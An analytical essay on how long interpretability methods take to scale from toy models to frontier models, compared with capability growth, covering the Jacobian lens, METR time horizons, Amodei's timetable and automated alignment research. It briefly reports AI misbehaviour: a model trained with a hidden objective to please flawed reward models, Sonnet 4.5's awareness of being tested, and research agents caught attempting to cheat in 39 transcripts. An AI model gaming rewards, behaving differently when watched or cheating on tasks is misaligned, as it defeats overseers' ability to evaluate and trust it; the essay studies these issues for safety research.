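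Theoretical work may be worth doing early even if it saves no time. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Tom Henighan compared the superposition hypothesis to the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. The caloric theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to work out the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan's point is that a theory developed on small models could likewise turn out to be false and still produce methods that last. This argument doesn't establish how early to start.

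### A method first shown on a production model

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with a summary called *A global workspace in language models*. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that had no toy-scale demonstration of its own. The lens lists the words that a model's internal state disposes it to say, now or later. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the team checked the main ones on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

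The lens asks how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would alter the stream at the final layer, where the model chooses words. It averages the answer over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $t'$ is the same token or any later one, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The average matters because the result from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it uses that concept in that prompt. This gives one square matrix per layer, and reading an activation takes one multiplication by that matrix followed by the model's usual last step.

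The researchers tested the lens by asking the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of a few lens directions, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping one item for another along the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped along the remainder.

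The paper also applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please flawed reward models. On ordinary prompts, including arithmetic questions, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective.

The lens was much easier to scale to a large model than an SAE. Because it has no dictionary to train, it can't have dead features and needs no scaling laws to choose a dictionary size. This suggests that a method's lag depends heavily on how much has to be trained for each model. If so, eight to nine months may be a reasonable guess for the lag of another kind of learned dictionary, but a poor one for methods that work directly from the model's weights.

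Whether the lens skipped the toy stage depends on what counts as the method. The lens refines the logit lens, an older tool that applies the model's last step directly to middle layers, which amounts to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. Other researchers had already used averaged Jacobians to map one concept to another, such as a musician to an instrument. If that earlier work counts, the early stage took place before the project, under other names. The paper also came out about nine months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so the work on that model may have taken as long as the move from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet.

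A team that first tried the idea on a tiny transformer could have found nothing and stopped. When the researchers told models to keep a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often in larger models. The paper leaves open whether small models have the same structure, a less reliable version of it, or none. The small-scale work came afterwards, as in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces an example on an open model.

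### How far capabilities move during the lag

If capabilities double every $D$ days, they grow over a lag of $L$ days by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

The usual measure is the time horizon calculated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled human takes. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days since 2019. The table uses doubling times of 89 days, 196 days and four months, a round figure close to the middle estimate.

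| Lag | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, toy to frontier (230 days) | 6× | 3.7× | 2.3× |
| Transcoders, toy to frontier (283 days) | 9× | 5× | 2.7× |
| Attribution graphs, toy to working use (20 months) | about 115× | 32× | 9× |
| SAEs, toy to working use (24 months) | about 290× | 64× | 13× |

Because growth is exponential, small disagreements about the trend become large over these lags. Estimates of growth differ by a factor of two or three over the time from toy model to frontier model, and by a factor of more than ten over the time to working use. They also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days, which would lower the 6× in the table to 4.3×.

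METR's estimates for individual models also show uneven growth. GPT-4, the strongest model when the one-layer paper came out, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released eight days before the Sonnet features appeared, had one of 5 or 6 minutes. The frontier horizon therefore less than doubled during the SAE lag. During the transcoder lag, it grew by a factor of ten or more, reaching about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a planner who knew the long-run trend exactly would have overestimated growth in the first period and underestimated it in the second.

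Over two years, the ups and downs partly cancel. The horizon grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which reached 214 minutes. That is close to the growth a four-month doubling time predicts over the period SAEs took to reach working use.

We can also use the table to estimate how early to start. Suppose an auditor wants a tool in working use by the time models can do a month of skilled work, about 160 hours. If the tool takes as long to scale as SAEs did, and the length of task models can do doubles every four months, researchers would have to publish the toy-scale demonstration when the best models can do 2.5-hour tasks. With an 89-day doubling, that falls to about half an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of more than five hours in January 2026, so on either trend a method that needs as long as SAEs did would have had to start before then. Methods that are already well developed, or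 that require little training, need much less lead time.

### What task length does not measure

How hard a model is to interpret depends on such things as the width of its residual stream, its number of layers and how many features are active at once. The time horizon doesn't measure these directly, and developers can lengthen it by training a model further on long tasks without changing the model's size. The sixfold increase in horizon describes how much more a model can do by the time a tool is ready. That is a reason to want the tool, but it doesn't mean the tool is six times less adequate or show how much work is left.

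The horizon is also narrow and imprecise. It covers software and research engineering tasks, and it is measured at a 50% success rate, far below what most users would accept. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

The problems that auditors care about also don't necessarily grow with task length. Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made its evaluations harder to trust, regardless of how long they lasted.

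### Amodei's timetable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described interpretability as being in a race with model intelligence. In his 2025 essay, Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gave dates for both sides:

- AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.
- Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.
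- He would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, as a kind of MRI scan for models, within five to ten years.

On these dates, the full diagnostic tool would arrive between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after the earliest date for the systems he most wants to examine. The 2027 goal is more modest but still hard to reach with a new method. If a method first shown on a toy model in spring 2025 developed as quickly as SAEs did, it would come into working use in spring 2027, with little time left to make it reliable. The goal therefore depended mostly on methods that already existed. By 2026, Anthropic was using those methods in its system cards to investigate particular behaviours, which is a narrower task than reliably detecting most problems.

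As evidence that interpretability was advancing quickly, Amodei pointed out that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. Both were demonstrations on frontier models, which were the faster part of the two histories.

He wanted to gain time with export controls on chips, which he thought could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. One year would cover the move from a toy model to a frontier model in either history. Only the full two years would cover the time to working use, with no time left over. He isn't a neutral source for these estimates, because Anthropic would gain commercially from a longer lead and, as he says in the essay, hopes to profit from interpretability itself.

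### Whether automated research shortens the lag

If AI systems did much of the research, an eight-month lag might shrink to a few weeks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) discusses whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help developers build the next model.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence since then. In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems such as deception and sycophancy. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and trained it for about half an hour per attempt. A separate program scored the results on benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on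 models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea on the seven problems for which human researchers had submitted one. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it.

A factor of 4.7 is a small step compared with going from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet. In an experiment more relevant to scale, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents could skip the small models because each attempt on the large one was quick enough to repeat.

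Both experiments had a score to improve, but interpretability has no agreed score. An agent told to lower an SAE's loss could do so without finding better features. Some agents also broke clear rules. In the study of ten problems, a monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do interpretability work. For each of 20 concepts, an agent wrote test sentences, searched the 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and chose the feature that fitted best. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that separate the concept from similar text (92.9 against 98.9), but much worse at finding features that steer the model towards it (31.5 against 57.8). They also often misread their own measurements.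 The benchmark tests how well agents use a finished SAE, which is a narrower skill than inventing a method or making it work on a larger model.

Agents could still remove some of the manual work. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues) describes a system that answers questions about an attribution graph, which otherwise takes experts hours to analyse. But someone has to check the answers. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent can agree with human explanations and still have deeper problems, and there is often no known right answer to compare with. Chenhao Tan, who builds such agents, argued in a talk that the bottleneck had already moved in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing them. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) proposes checking whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated and whether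 its findings generalise.

Faster research on interpretability helps only if capabilities don't speed up as much. If automation makes interpretability research $a$ times faster and capability research $b$ times faster, the growth during the lag becomes

$$2^{(L/D)\,(b/a)}$$

With $a = b$, the factor is the same as before, and all that changes is that everything happens sooner.

The need for people to check results makes this worse. Suppose agents cut half of a 230-day lag to a quarter of its length, but people still spend the other half checking results. The lag falls to about 144 days. If capabilities double every 89 days, they grow 3-fold during the lag instead of 6-fold. If automation also halves the doubling time, they grow more than 9-fold, so interpretability would be further behind than without automation. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the work people still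 have to do could determine whether automation helps interpretability keep up.

There is little evidence on whether $a$ or $b$ will be larger. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, agents' scores rose with their general capability, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so a model that is better at interpretability will usually be better at other research too. Capability research also has results that are easier to score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's work suggests that safety research can gain a lot from automation where it has good benchmarks. A trusted measure of whether an interpretability explanation is correct might therefore shorten the lag more than an earlier start on any single method.
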